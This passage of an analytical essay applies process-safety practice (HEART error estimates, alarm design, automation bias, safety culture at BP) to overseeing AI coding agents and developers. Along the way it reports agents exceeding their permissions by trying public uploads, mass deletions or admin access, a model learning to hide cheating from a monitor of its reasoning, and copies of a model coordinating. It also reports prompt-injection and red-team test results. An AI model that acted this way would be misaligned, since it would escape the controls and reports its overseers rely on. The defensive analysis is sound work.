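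The multipliers have held up fairly well. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, assessed about 25,000 papers and other sources, found 180 papers with suitable data, and kept 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged. Being unfamiliar with a task can multiply errors by about 17, while boredom multiplies them by only about 1.4. They added two conditions, distraction (a multiplier of up to 4) and time of day (2.4). People are least reliable at around three in the morning. If the crane team worked then and the full time-of-day factor applied, the estimate would rise to about 0.043.

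The result is still a judgement, and two analysts can reach very different figures for the same job. The method is better at comparing situations than at predicting an exact error rate. Speakers at a process safety congress in April 2026 made a similar point about an older technique, according to AIChE's *Five Takeaways from This Year's GCPS*. HSE warns companies against precise, usually very low, probabilities of human failure that lack documented assumptions or data.

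### Six assumptions

This practice depends on assumptions that seldom need stating on a plant:

1. The hazard does not react to the people managing it.
2. Instruments show the hazard's state with a known error.
3. An alarm leaves time to act, and there is a safe state to return to.
4. The operator is known, trained and present.
5. The errors that matter happen in operation more than in setting goals, permissions and tests.
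6. People do the work, and machines are their tools.

HSE would add caveats to several of these assumptions even for a chemical plant. For AI development, some need only similar caveats, but others are false.

### The hazard does not react to the people managing it

A tank of petrol behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. Operators who study a reactor for a year understand it better, and their study does not make its behaviour harder to interpret. Saboteurs do react to scrutiny, but plants treat sabotage as a separate security problem.

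A capable model can influence the people who are supposed to control it. It can recognise some tests, and it may also pressure those people, as Mythos 5 did with its false identities, or win their trust, as the agent does in Mylius's auditor scenario. Unlike a pressure gauge reading, an agent's explanation for an action is therefore both evidence for the reviewer and a possible way for the agent to mislead the reviewer.

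Penalising a model during training for what a monitor finds can gradually make the hazard harder to detect. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

The assumption that a hazard does not react to people fails for capable agents, although it still holds for many everyday faults, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder because it misread a file path. In practice, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a fault was a reaction to someone or an ordinary error.

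### Instruments show the hazard's state

A pressure gauge has a stated accuracy, technicians calibrate it, and an engineer can in principle compare a valve's reported position with the valve itself. Plants have still had serious accidents because operators could not see what was happening. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators failed to diagnose a valve that had stuck open, partly because of a badly designed control panel and the distraction of 100 alarms. At Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, the control system gave a false reading of a valve's position. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet was closed, causing an explosion and fires that injured 26 people.

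AI developers have better instruments in one respect, because software can record every command an agent runs. But a reviewer may not be able to tell from the record what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that approval requests contained too little information for users in 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

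*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Nancy Leveson's work to AI and includes observability among the conditions for control, meaning that whoever controls a system must be able to find out what state it is in. A user who sees only a script's name can't do this, however carefully they read the request.

People's own impressions are a poor guide to how well or how quickly they work with AI. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. It also cites a study in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them faster when they had taken 19% longer. Both results come from earlier tools, so the size of the effects may have changed, but they show that people can misjudge AI-assisted work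 in these ways.

This assumption holds only in part. Developers can observe a model's actions well, the consequences less well and its aims hardly at all. They can make consequences easier to see by showing reviewers which files a command would delete or where it would send data. The destination matters because an upload that is routine when it goes to a company's private storage may be a serious leak when it goes to a public site.

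### An alarm leaves time to act

An operator whose tank is overfilling usually has a few minutes to stop the pump, and stopping it puts the system in a safe state. People do not always use that time. At Milford Haven, for example, staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

An agent can cause harm with a single command before anyone can respond to an alarm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another case, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. An automatic check blocked the agent in both cases. If the check had only raised an alarm, someone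 might not have read it until after the report was public.

OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving severe alerts could interrupt an attack that develops over days, like the one on Hugging Face, but it would do little about an irreversible command that takes a second.

Developers can give reviewers more time to decide by making the agent wait for approval. Unlike a filling tank, a paused agent can wait for hours. But if a session produces 200 requests and each takes 15 seconds to consider, the reviewer needs 50 minutes to get through them and has a strong incentive to stop reading them.

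Stopping an agent is also usually easier than shutting down a refinery, which can take hours and has dangers of its own. But stopping an agent doesn't retrieve leaked data or affect a copy that staff have forgotten. The assumption holds for actions that can wait or be undone, but not for irreversible actions that go ahead at once. A developer could use that distinction to decide which actions need approval.

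### The operator is known, trained and present

Plant managers know who is on shift and what each person is competent to do. Even so, HSE warns against treating operators as superhuman, and against assuming that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and immediately take the right action.

Some people who supervise agents are the developer's own staff, but far more are customers. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people to study, among other things, whether someone without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. A refinery would have to establish that a person can operate a control panel before putting them in charge of it. An AI company can study its users' abilities after release because most coding errors are easy to correct, although the same product also runs commands that can delete a company's database.

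Often nobody is watching an AI agent while it works. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses Claude Code for research that runs overnight and delivers finished changes for review in the morning. Autonomous agents are meant to run unattended, so this isn't a staffing failure, but any safeguard that requires a person's immediate response is missing during those hours.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that the freedom they gave agents varied more from one developer to another than from one activity to another. In a process plant, by contrast, the danger of a task should determine how closely someone supervises it. The sample was not representative, because the researchers recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey service. The questionnaire also asked respondents whether they were human, and five answered that they were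 bots or language models.

The assumption fails for public users. It could hold for a small group inside an AI developer, such as the people on call for severe alerts, if the company trains them, checks their competence and makes sure someone is always available.

### Errors happen mainly in operation

HSE uses the term "active failure" for an error with immediate consequences, such as opening the wrong valve. Latent failures, such as poor design, ineffective training or unclear responsibilities, happen earlier and are less visible. HSE considers them at least as dangerous, so process safety has never been only about operator error. But analysts usually apply techniques such as HEART to a person carrying out a defined task, with the goal and equipment already settled.

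A person using an agent does less of the task and spends more effort defining it. The important decisions are what the agent should achieve, which systems it can reach and when it should stop. The misconfigured evaluations of 2026 were failures in these decisions, and so was giving agents hacking tasks that were impossible to complete.

Claude Code users can write permission rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule by June 2026. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive.

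A setting needs more scrutiny than a single approval because an error in it affects every command it covers. Suppose a person wrongly approves 0.3% of dangerous commands, which is HEART's base rate for the crane, and an agent proposes 1,000 of them over a year. If the errors are independent, about three commands get through. Suppose instead that the person writes one rule covering all 1,000 commands, with the same 0.3% chance of getting it wrong. The average is still three, but either none of the commands get through or all 1,000 do. There is also no later approval at which someone might notice the error.

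The assumption fails, and the remedy is familiar from engineering design. As with a work permit, someone other than the person who wrote the agent's permissions should review them before the agent starts, and they should expire when the job ends.

### People do the work, and machines are their tools

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automating a plant can leave its operators less prepared to intervene. Designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators must then watch a system that seldom fails and take over when it does. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they no longer practise. They may also have to take over in a harder situation than usual, because the automation has already failed to handle it. Better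 automation makes these problems worse because it fails less often and gives operators less practice.

Claude Code's auto mode has a similar arrangement, in which a separate model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system reverts to requiring the user's approval. The user may not have reviewed a request for hours and now has to judge the hardest ones.

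A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice. The computer was usually right, but people who had it missed events that it failed to flag and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the computer did better at monitoring.

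Dobbe gives the example of a 2016 crash in which a Tesla using its Autopilot feature drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators acknowledged human error, but also found that the car's design had allowed the driver to rely too much on the automation and disengage for long periods. Dobbe cites the lesson that operator error is a product of the operator's environment. He also reports other researchers' warning that human oversight can become a rubber stamp, leaving frontline staff to take the blame for a system they hardly control.

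### How often people approve without checking

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. This figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

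In a controlled trial, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

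In the tank example from the earlier layer-of-protection analysis, an operator's response to an alarm had a 1 in 10 chance of failing. Approval failed in 86% of cases in this trial, so an analyst who assumed 1 in 10 would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than eight.

The trial also allows a rough test of whether a person adds anything to the automatic check. People rejected six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two checks together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone. At their overall rate of 13.6%, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but the shortfall suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise.

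Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a change to it. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a deleted file would have done them no harm. They might have been more careful with their own code. However, the test commands were clearly dangerous, and a dangerous command in real use may be less obvious.

The company's data from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison was not randomized, so users in the two modes may have been doing different work, and a model graded the severity of the harm.

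Other evidence suggests that many people avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, and attributes its use to hundreds of requests per session, many of them uninformative. HSE would see avoiding the requests as a violation that designers had encouraged, and would try to remove the reason for it before blaming the user.

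Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. They may regard the code as the product and the actions only as a way to produce it, although a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than others. This does not show that awareness makes people careless, because heavy users may encounter more incidents, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will get developers to review actions closely.

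Users who approve fewer of an agent's steps may still be supervising it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. This resembles an experienced plant operator who watches the trend and intervenes when something looks wrong. It can work well for errors that develop gradually, but it can't stop a harmful command that the agent has already run.

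Removing approval requests also shifts work to code review. At businesses that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes this bottleneck in a longitudinal study of a company with a mandate to double output. If output doubles while the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same, each change gets half as much review time on average. A plant that doubled its throughput would have to reconsider its staffing under management of change, and an AI developer could treat a productivity target the same way.

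The assumption already fails for many software development tasks. People still choose the goals and are responsible for the results, but agents carry out more of the steps in between, and other models increasingly check their work.

### Component, operator or adversary

If an AI agent is more than a tool, its developer has to decide whether to treat it like equipment that fails, a person who makes errors, or an intruder who wants to cause harm. Process plants have methods for all three, and the choice affects the safeguards.

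| View of the agent | What a failure is | Safeguards it implies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | An output outside the specification | A required failure rate, repeated tests, a second check of a different design | Tests may not predict behaviour in real use |
| Operator | An error, or a shortcut taken to finish the task | Competence checks for each task, clear instructions, limited authority, an acceptable way to report failure | The agent may not respond to instructions and supervision as a person would |
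| Adversary | An attempt to defeat the controls | Isolation, permissions it cannot change, monitors it cannot influence, simulated attacks | Work is slower, and ordinary errors can look hostile |

The same event can fit all three descriptions. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An engineer might record this as an output error, a supervisor as a mistake by someone who didn't know the right role, and a security officer as an attempt to gain power. A developer cannot tell from the log which description is right, but does not need to, because making the administrative role unavailable would prevent the harm in every case.

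Other safeguards depend on whether the developer treats the agent as an operator or an adversary. HSE advises employers to explain the reasons for rules and to involve workers in writing them, because people are less likely to break a rule they understand. If the agent is treated as an operator, this suggests telling it how it is monitored and what triggers the monitoring, but an adversarial agent could use that information to avoid detection. A developer might reasonably explain what is forbidden and why, while keeping the details of the monitor secret.

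The views also differ on whether one copy of a model may check another. Two copies of a component share the same design faults, which already weakens the check. If the model is treated as an adversary, its copies might also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did on their improvised message board. Treating agents as operators makes the arrangement seem more acceptable, since colleagues routinely check each other's work, but two copies of one model are more alike than almost any two colleagues.

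Apollo Research tested auto mode under the adversary view, spending two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones it would miss. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate of failures in ordinary use.

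The adversary may also be an outsider who hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to read, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check. OpenAI has since released a new version of that check. Ten repetitions of one scenario are not ten independent tests, so the result for Claude is less certain than it would be with 720 independent attempts. With 72 independent scenarios and no successes, the true rate for new scenarios could still be about 4%.

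Whether to treat an agent as an adversary, an operator or a component should depend more on the possible consequences than on a general theory of what agents are. Treating a harmless agent as an adversary wastes time, but treating an adversary as a conscientious colleague could release it from containment. The extra time is therefore justified when the agent would have access to model weights, monitoring systems or the open internet. For ordinary changes that someone can reverse, treating the agent as an operator leads to more practical measures, such as setting achievable tasks. Treating it as a component can provide failure rates in both cases, as long as nobody assumes that it behaves the same way in a test as in use.

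### What carries over unchanged

People who supervise agents have the same physical and mental limits as plant operators, so much of the older advice applies directly. Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. A developer that counts only the hours saved would miss this. Under the alarm guide EEMUA 191, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for a control-room operator in normal operation. Permission requests differ from alarms, but a company could set a similar limit on how many security decisions it expects from one person.

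Interface design matters for the same reason. HSE estimates that most people notice a written warning, half read it and only a third comply with it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways to ask users for fewer and better decisions. Devin, another coding agent, asks users to approve a plan and later the finished code. OpenAI's Codex runs operations inside a restricted environment without asking, and requests approval only when an operation would cross the boundary. When Wu and colleagues asked what would justify greater autonomy, more than half of the responses were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible, which is similar to what a plant engineer would require of a new pump.

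Handover between shifts is another old problem. At a nuclear reprocessing plant, one shift pumped the contents of a tank towards the sea, assuming the tank held only a watery liquid. Radioactive solids were floating in it, and the contamination reached a beach. An AI agent that runs overnight adds another handover, from software to the person who arrives in the morning. That person needs to know whether the task is finished, which actions the agent attempted, which ones the controls blocked and which permissions the agent still has.

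Fatigue is most obviously a concern for people on call, such as those who answer OpenAI's severe alerts. Someone woken at three in the morning would be working when people are least reliable, might be short of sleep and could face behaviour they had never seen before. HEART gives each of these conditions a multiplier. Pausing the agents by default helps, because they stay paused if the responder is confused or undecided.

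SaferAI's scores don't show whether any safety framework limits reviewers' workload or sets rules for handovers. OpenAI's alert procedure and Anthropic's auto mode address parts of the problem, but the first is a response to an incident and the second is a product feature. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. However, the article covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring rather than a developer's internal research agents, and awareness does little to prevent an error that people make without thinking.

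A framework could include a more useful commitment by borrowing the design of Anthropic's trial. Airport security services insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An AI developer could add harmless imitations of dangerous commands to its reviewers' queues, measure the share they catch, and reduce the workload or add an automatic check when that share falls below a stated level. This commitment would have a trigger and produce evidence, so it would pass the test for an analogue if the company also named an owner.

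## Safety culture

A test with imitation commands would measure how often reviewers notice danger, but not whether they would then stop a run that their managers want finished. That depends on the company's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how people treat safety in practice. The term became common after an international group of nuclear safety advisers used it to explain the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

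People often mistake a company's stated values or safety climate for its safety culture, because both are easier to find out. Stated values are the priorities a company announces. Safety climate is how employees perceive the treatment of safety at a particular time, which researchers measure with questionnaires. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the concept of safety climate in 1980 after surveying workers in 20 Israeli factories.

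What managers say, what staff believe and what people do can differ at a single site. Managers may announce that safety comes first, and staff may sincerely agree in a survey, while a supervisor puts off the same inspection for the third month running. BP's goal for its refineries was "no accidents, no harm to people", and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar line, "We build for safety at every step". An outsider can't tell from either statement what happens when a safety check threatens a deadline. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, wrote in a resignation letter of having repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

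### How process safety came to study culture

On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The refinery had two fatal incidents in 2004, and another two serious incidents followed within five months of the explosion. While still investigating, the US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety culture.

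BP appointed an 11-member panel, usually called the Baker panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. Its members included Nancy Leveson, whose theory underlies STPA, and Dennis Hendershot, a specialist in inherently safer design. Its charter covered all five of BP's American refineries and excluded assigning blame or duplicating the search for the cause of the explosion. The panel wanted to know which beliefs and assumptions lay behind BP's decisions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

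The panel surveyed the workforce at all five refineries and interviewed more than 700 people, about half of them hourly workers. At four refineries, the panel's staff chose which of BP's hourly workers to interview from lists that the company and the union had compiled together. Nobody from BP or the union sat in on these interviews or made a transcript, and the panel promised not to tell BP what the workers had said. Senior refinery managers had a company lawyer present at their interviews. Technical consultants also inspected the refineries to see whether people followed the safety systems or had only "paper systems". These inspections provided evidence of what people did, in addition to the safety climate measured by the survey.

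Carolyn Merritt, then chair of the Chemical Safety Board, acknowledged in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt* that BP had paid for the review, but she judged it thorough, independent and credible.

BP's managers had judged process safety by injury rates, which had improved because the company had worked hard on personal safety. Bowman, a panel member who had previously run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, told a congressional committee that reliance on injury data had created a false sense of confidence (Bowman, 2007, *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman*).

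Culture differed among the five BP refineries. The Baker panel found a very open and trusting environment at Cherry Point in Washington State, but found that BP had not established one at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. A single assessment of the culture at OpenAI or Anthropic could miss equally large differences between teams. Trust was also not enough to ensure safe practice, since the panel found instances of staff tolerating serious departures from it at every refinery, including Cherry Point.

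BP accepted all ten recommendations, including five years under an independent monitor, according to The Independent. The Macondo well exploded in 2010, just over three years later. The well belonged to BP's exploration business, which the panel had not reviewed, so the accident shows that a good review of one part of a company gives little assurance about the rest. It is not evidence that the refineries failed to improve.

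### Normalisation of deviance and production pressure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven crew members. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles had returned safely, and NASA gradually began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

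People usually have a sensible reason the first time they depart from a rule. When nothing bad happens, they do it again, and newcomers learn the departure as the normal method. Eventually nobody sees it as a deviation to report. At Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board found that operators had often filled the tower above the level in the written procedure during earlier start-ups, partly to protect a furnace from damage. Experience can make such a habit look safe when it isn't. If a shortcut has a 1 in 50 chance of causing an accident each time, there is a 55% chance that people can use it 30 times in a row without one.

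Production pressure, the pressure to maintain output or meet a deadline, often gives people a sensible reason to cut corners. It can do harm even if no manager tells them to. The Baker panel did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs. It did find a short-term focus, high rates of overtime, and so many well-intentioned initiatives from head office that they overloaded refinery staff.

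At AI developers, the pressure comes from release dates and competitors. OpenAI recognised this in 2023, when the first version of its Preparedness Framework promised regular safety drills to test the company against "the pressures of our business and our own culture" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). An account of one drill, including who objected to the imaginary launch and what their managers did, would be much better evidence than the promise. Mowshowitz argued that several groups should each be able to veto a risky release, because the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch could only advise.

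Normalisation of deviance is one possible reason OpenAI staff let work continue after seeing the agents' message board. To test this, an investigator would have to ask whether the staff had seen similar behaviour before and what happened when someone reported it.

### What documents can show

SaferAI's study of twelve safety frameworks had separate criteria for risk culture and for speaking up. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for their channels for speaking up, among the highest scores in the study.

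Even 90% is weak evidence of culture, because it measures what a company has written. BP had a code of conduct, a health and safety management framework called "Getting HSE Right", a set of "Golden Rules" and several layers of technical standards. The Baker panel still found that the company's management system did not ensure timely compliance with its internal process safety standards. A reporting channel can also exist without anyone using it. If a company receives no reports in a year, its staff may have had nothing to report, or they may have been afraid to speak up.

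A company's staffing and spending are evidence of its safety culture that is relatively hard to fake. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had then secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A broken promise about resources is better evidence than Leike's remark because records can confirm it.

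Outsiders can also observe turnover. The Baker panel thought that frequent changes of plant manager had weakened leadership on process safety at BP. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Johannes Heidecke, another head of safety, has since left. People change jobs often throughout the AI industry, so these changes may be weak evidence about safety in particular. Turnover still means that people who make commitments may not stay in their roles long enough to carry them out.

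### Speaking up

For years OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or lose their vested shares, which were often most of their pay. The practice became public in May 2024 after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. OpenAI then released former staff from the agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to drop such agreements, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns and support open criticism. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

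The law now gives some employees more protection. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing them for reporting a breach of the statute or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. The European Union's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

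SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed such a risk might not qualify. A warning that the company moves too fast would probably be too general to be protected, although employees often experience a poor safety culture that way.

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such cases from outside. After The Wall Street Journal reported on October 2 that three safety researchers had left, OpenAI said it had parted with them for breaking its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, objected that it had disclosed too little. He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify so serious a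 step. Most companies would dismiss researchers for passing trade secrets to a competitor, but dismissing them for showing a regulator evidence of danger would be alarming. Some colleagues may decide it is safer to say nothing if they can't tell which is closer to what happened.

### Robinson's case against OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time and explained why in an October 3 essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

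OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson calls it trial and error and argues that it guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He attributes the method to the company's character. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he writes that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence begin with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

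Former OpenAI engineer David Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, such as aviation and nuclear power. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he wants redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that an inevitable human error does not lead to disaster. He also wants researchers to develop the new science needed to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. He thinks stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside the companies, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

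The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes OpenAI's reply that it was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure". OpenAI said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and pointed to stronger security in its test environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. All of this may be true and still not answer Robinson's complaint about the pace and confidence of the people who run the safeguards.

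The weakest part of Robinson's argument is its history, because aviation and nuclear power also learned from their failures, and many of their rules exist because people died. In a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he adds the premise his argument needs, that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown, so there might be no second attempt. People can accept iterative deployment if they think AI failures will stay small enough to repair, but if they expect an unrecoverable failure, they have to find the faults beforehand, as reactor designers do. Much of the disagreement between Robinson and his former employer may therefore be about the size of the worst failure, and culture may determine which estimate people act on.

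### Departing staff as witnesses

People who resign and write about it are not a random sample of a company's staff. If ten people leave a company of 4,000 and publish similar complaints, the other 3,990 may disagree with them, or agree and keep quiet. The ten may also have influenced one another, so their complaints can't be treated as independent observations.

Their complaints differ more than headlines suggest. Leike wrote about products taking priority over safety, and Robinson about overconfidence. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Sharma spoke of "pressures to set aside what matters most" but tied his worries to crises well beyond AI, and that the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned the same week over advertisements in ChatGPT. Not all four complaints are evidence about the risk of a catastrophic accident.

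Some readers of Robinson's essay also questioned his motives and wanted every departing critic to disclose how much company stock they hold. Disclosure would be useful, but owning stock could either encourage or discourage criticism. Money from shares makes it easier to speak out, but an employee who still owns them has a financial reason not to damage the company. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his own. Matias (2026), a researcher who knows him, describes him as principled and pragmatic, though this is only a character reference.

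The objection is a good reason not to treat former employees' views as representative of staff opinion, but it matters much less when they report specific events. One person can establish that managers cancelled a test or ignored a warning if a record or a second person confirms it, whether or not that person is typical of the staff. The coverage of Robinson's essay contains little evidence of this kind. He relies mostly on incidents that OpenAI had already disclosed and on his own judgement of their cause. That judgement is worth hearing because he spent three and a half years at the company, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree.

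An Atlantic article of May 2025 drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. The article reported that before Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023, the board had learned of a breach of the company's procedure for approving releases. Interviews with 90 people are much better evidence than one person's account, but reporters can only interview people who agree to talk. The Baker panel could choose its interviewees because BP had agreed to give it access.

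### Fast correction as a sign of health

OpenAI's defenders could point out that the company corrects itself quickly and makes real sacrifices to do so. It paused training after incidents, and in September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, reportedly said that the model had done poorly in alignment tests and shown more deception. Somebody found this problem, reported it and persuaded executives to give up a product launch, whereas in an organisation with a poor safety culture, middle managers often don't pass bad news on.

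The cancelled release is the best evidence for this view because it came before any harm to the public. The pauses are weaker evidence because almost any company acts after a serious and embarrassing accident, as BP did. The Baker panel noted that BP had committed large resources after the explosion and that its executives had become more visibly committed to process safety "in recent months". It welcomed these changes but still found significant cultural problems at all five refineries.

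A company also has to keep correcting problems after attention fades. The panel warned that years without an accident can breed complacency and that "People can forget to be afraid." OpenAI's reforms were only months old at the end of 2026, so it was too early to know whether they would last through a year with no incidents and a strong competitor.

### What would settle the question

A staff survey would be a reasonable start, provided that outsiders run it, keep the answers anonymous and publish the response rate. The results should cover each team separately. In a company of 3,000 people, 90% could say they feel free to stop unsafe work while 20 of the 30 who answer severe alerts say they don't. The company-wide result would look excellent, even though those 20 people decide whether to stop an agent overnight.

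Survey answers also need checking against behaviour. Employees may say what they think the company wants to hear, and those who have only worked at fast-moving companies may not know what a careful one is like. The questions and records below are suggestions for an AI developer.

| Issue | A question for staff | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | Would your manager support you if you paused a run and the alert proved false? | How often staff paused work, and how managers treated those who were wrong |
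| Bad news | Have you seen a safety problem that you did not report? | How long warnings took to reach someone who could act on them |
| Production pressure | Has a deadline shortened a safety test that you worked on? | Planned and actual testing time before each release |
| Normalised deviance | Which safety rules does your team usually ignore? | Exceptions and overdue repairs that managers extended more than once |

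Refineries in some parts of the United States must do something similar. The Washington Administrative Code's *Process safety culture assessment* requires a written assessment at least every five years, by a team that includes an employee representative and someone who knows refinery operations. California's refinery rule, adopted in 2017, also requires culture assessments (California Department of Industrial Relations, 2026). It covers both climate and behaviour, since employers must understand staff's shared attitudes and beliefs about safety and evaluate how the company responds to hazard reports (Insurance Journal, 2017). In Contra Costa County, California, local officials review the assessments during their own inspections, under the rules in Contra Costa Health's *Safety Culture Assessments*.

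Some results of safety culture assessments are public. After an incident at the Martinez refinery in Contra Costa County, an oversight committee chose Scott Berger and Associates to assess the refinery's safety culture. The consultants began with the refinery's internal staff survey, then examined its safety management documents and interviewed people to see how managers applied them. An AI developer could commission a similar study without revealing anything about its models.

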